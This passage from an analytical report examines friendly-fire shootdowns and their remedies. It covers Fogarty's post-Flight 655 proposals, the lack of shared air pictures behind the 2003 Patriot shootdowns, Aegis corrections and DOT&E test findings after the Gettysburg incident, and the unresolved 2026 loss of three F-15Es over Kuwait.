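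Military modes do not help an airliner, because it cannot answer an encrypted challenge. The 1988 Department of Defense inquiry looked at other ways to keep civil traffic safe. Fogarty thought that a ship would probably not see an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat. He wanted the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, to tell airlines to climb to that height over land before crossing the Gulf. He also proposed sending a similar message directly to Iran. Crist rejected this second proposal because ICAO was already handling the matter.

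The Navy's radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft a ship was calling, so a pilot could hear one and assume it was for somebody else. Fogarty drafted a version that gave the aircraft's transponder code, position, altitude, course and speed, and adopting it would have cost almost nothing. Crist turned down this proposal too, because he considered the Navy's own revised warning adequate.

Fogarty seems to have had the better argument, since a pilot who hears his own code read out would almost certainly know that the call is for him. But reading out the code might not have saved Flight 655. Fogarty believed that the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centres to listen to the emergency frequency. New wording also could not fix the shortage of civil-band radios on ships, which had too few to monitor that frequency and speak to air traffic controllers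 at the same time.

Fogarty also suggested that some of the drones in live missile exercises should fly like airliners, with the proper transponder codes, close to simulated attackers. This would have given sailors the kind of experience with harmless but threatening-looking tracks that Patriot crews lacked in 2003.

### Sharing one air picture

The Defense Science Board judged that the communication links between Patriot, Aegis and the AWACS radar aircraft, and the ability to correlate tracks from their different sensors, were "simply not there", and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". It said people tended to assume that these systems routinely shared data and agreed on what each track was. Defense Department regulations may also have been an obstacle. Larry Lewis, the CNA analyst, briefed the board on the limits they placed on track correlation.

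The board hoped that some improvement would come from the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), a successor to Patriot that the United States was developing with European companies. Each MEADS battery was to have three radars covering every direction and close connections to other air defence systems. Patriot's fixed radar covers only a sector, so a MEADS crew would have seen more than a Patriot crew even if its links to other units had failed. Patriot was to become MEADS, piece by piece, by about 2015. The board expected this to be difficult and advised the Army to keep Patriot in good condition in the meantime. Its caution was justified, because in 2017 Hawley still described successors to Patriot as programmes in development.

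The Army has since looked to its Integrated Battle Command System to connect different kinds of radars and launchers to a common command network. In 2007, Hawley had listed a system of this sort among the expected improvements. The idea addresses a weakness in both Patriot shootdowns. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link to its battalion, and the E-3C's data included a friendly identification of the F/A-18C that never reached the Patriot track.

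A shared picture must be accurate to be safe, however, and accuracy is harder to maintain as more radars are added. The positions and bearings of each pair of radars have to be reconciled, and the number of pairs rises from one with two radars to 45 with ten. Aligning all ten to a common reference reduces the work to ten alignments, but then an error in the reference affects every radar. Sharing can also spread a mistake, as it may have done at Karbala. A good network would therefore let crews see where a label came from and whether a second report is independent of the first.

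The publicly described tests are not reassuring. The PDB-6 trial produced dropped tracks, wrong correlations and lost connections three years after the Iraq campaign. Navy ships have shared radar data through CEC for much longer than the Army has had anything comparable, yet the Navy had trouble with CEC as recently as 2025.

### Aegis corrections after the Gettysburg

The Navy acted faster after the Gettysburg shootdown than the Army had after 2003. By the time the Navy released the investigation in December 2025, it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Officials told TWZ that the Navy and its contractors were still working on those faults. The Navy had also begun 15 training initiatives, led by the centre that develops tactics for its surface ships.

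The money spent and courses started do not show how often a ship now loses a friendly aircraft's reply, which pilots would want to know. The official who described the software work said the Navy was "on a path" to clearing the backlog, so the work was not finished a year after the shootdown. According to Breaking Defense (2025), a Navy official could not say "with full confidence" that the service had dealt with everything that might go wrong.

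The independent evidence comes from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. Its review for the 2025 fiscal year, *Aegis Modernization Program*, covers tests that the Navy ran in March 2025 on USS Chosin, a cruiser of the same class as the Gettysburg. When the Chosin practised tracking with a destroyer over CEC, both Aegis and CEC had performance problems. The Navy had to shorten the test because the Chosin had mechanical and electrical faults.

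Testing also continued to show unreliable hardware and unstable software in the Aegis displays and the SPY-1 radar. DOT&E had told the Navy to correct these problems the year before and repeated the advice. Fogarty and Crowe had wanted the large screens to show more information in 1988, but the testers were concerned in 2025 that the display system might fail. A captain whose screen freezes has to rely on spoken reports, which is how the false altitude reached Captain Rogers.

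DOT&E was harshest about one recent version of the Aegis software and equipment, which it called "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability and concerns about availability. Suitability is whether a crew can keep a system running and available to do its job. DOT&E's verdict on this version's effectiveness, meaning whether it can do its job in combat, is classified. DOT&E had too little data to judge either quality for the wider family of versions that the Navy is still testing, and the Navy does not expect to finish those tests until the 2027 fiscal year.

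These findings do not show whether the post-Gettysburg corrections worked. The Chosin's tests took place less than three months after the shootdown, probably too early for most of the new software, and the review does not mention the Gettysburg or the IFF fault. It does show that the Navy was repairing a system with wider reliability problems, which make one lesson of the Gettysburg harder to apply. Crews can allow for a fault they know about, but when a ship's displays and radar fail now and then, they have to keep judging which parts of the picture they can trust at that moment.

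The training initiatives may matter as much as the software fixes, but a tactics course cannot replace time spent working with the people whose aircraft a ship is supposed to protect. The Gettysburg's crew had spent very little time doing so. Unless commanders can protect that time during a busy deployment, a future cruiser could have corrected software and well-trained operators who still don't know when their own carrier's jets are due back.

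### The F-15Es lost over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters were lost over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command called this "an apparent friendly fire incident". Valduga (2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*) reports that the Congressional Research Service also lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

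Accounts differ on who shot down the three US F-15Es. American officials at first blamed Kuwaiti air defences without specifying whether the missiles came from the ground or an aircraft. Stephen N R's *Iranian missile or friendly fire?* also attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, while CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* cites sources who call it a Kuwaiti friendly-fire incident. Later reports point to a fighter. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites people familiar with preliminary information who believed a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 might have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace. Officials had not confirmed this.

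None of these accounts cites a completed investigation or explains what the person who fired could see or what any identification system showed. If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, the losses may have little to do with Patriot or Aegis crews and their consoles. Until investigators publish their findings, the loss of the three jets is not evidence for or against any remedy the Army or Navy has tried.
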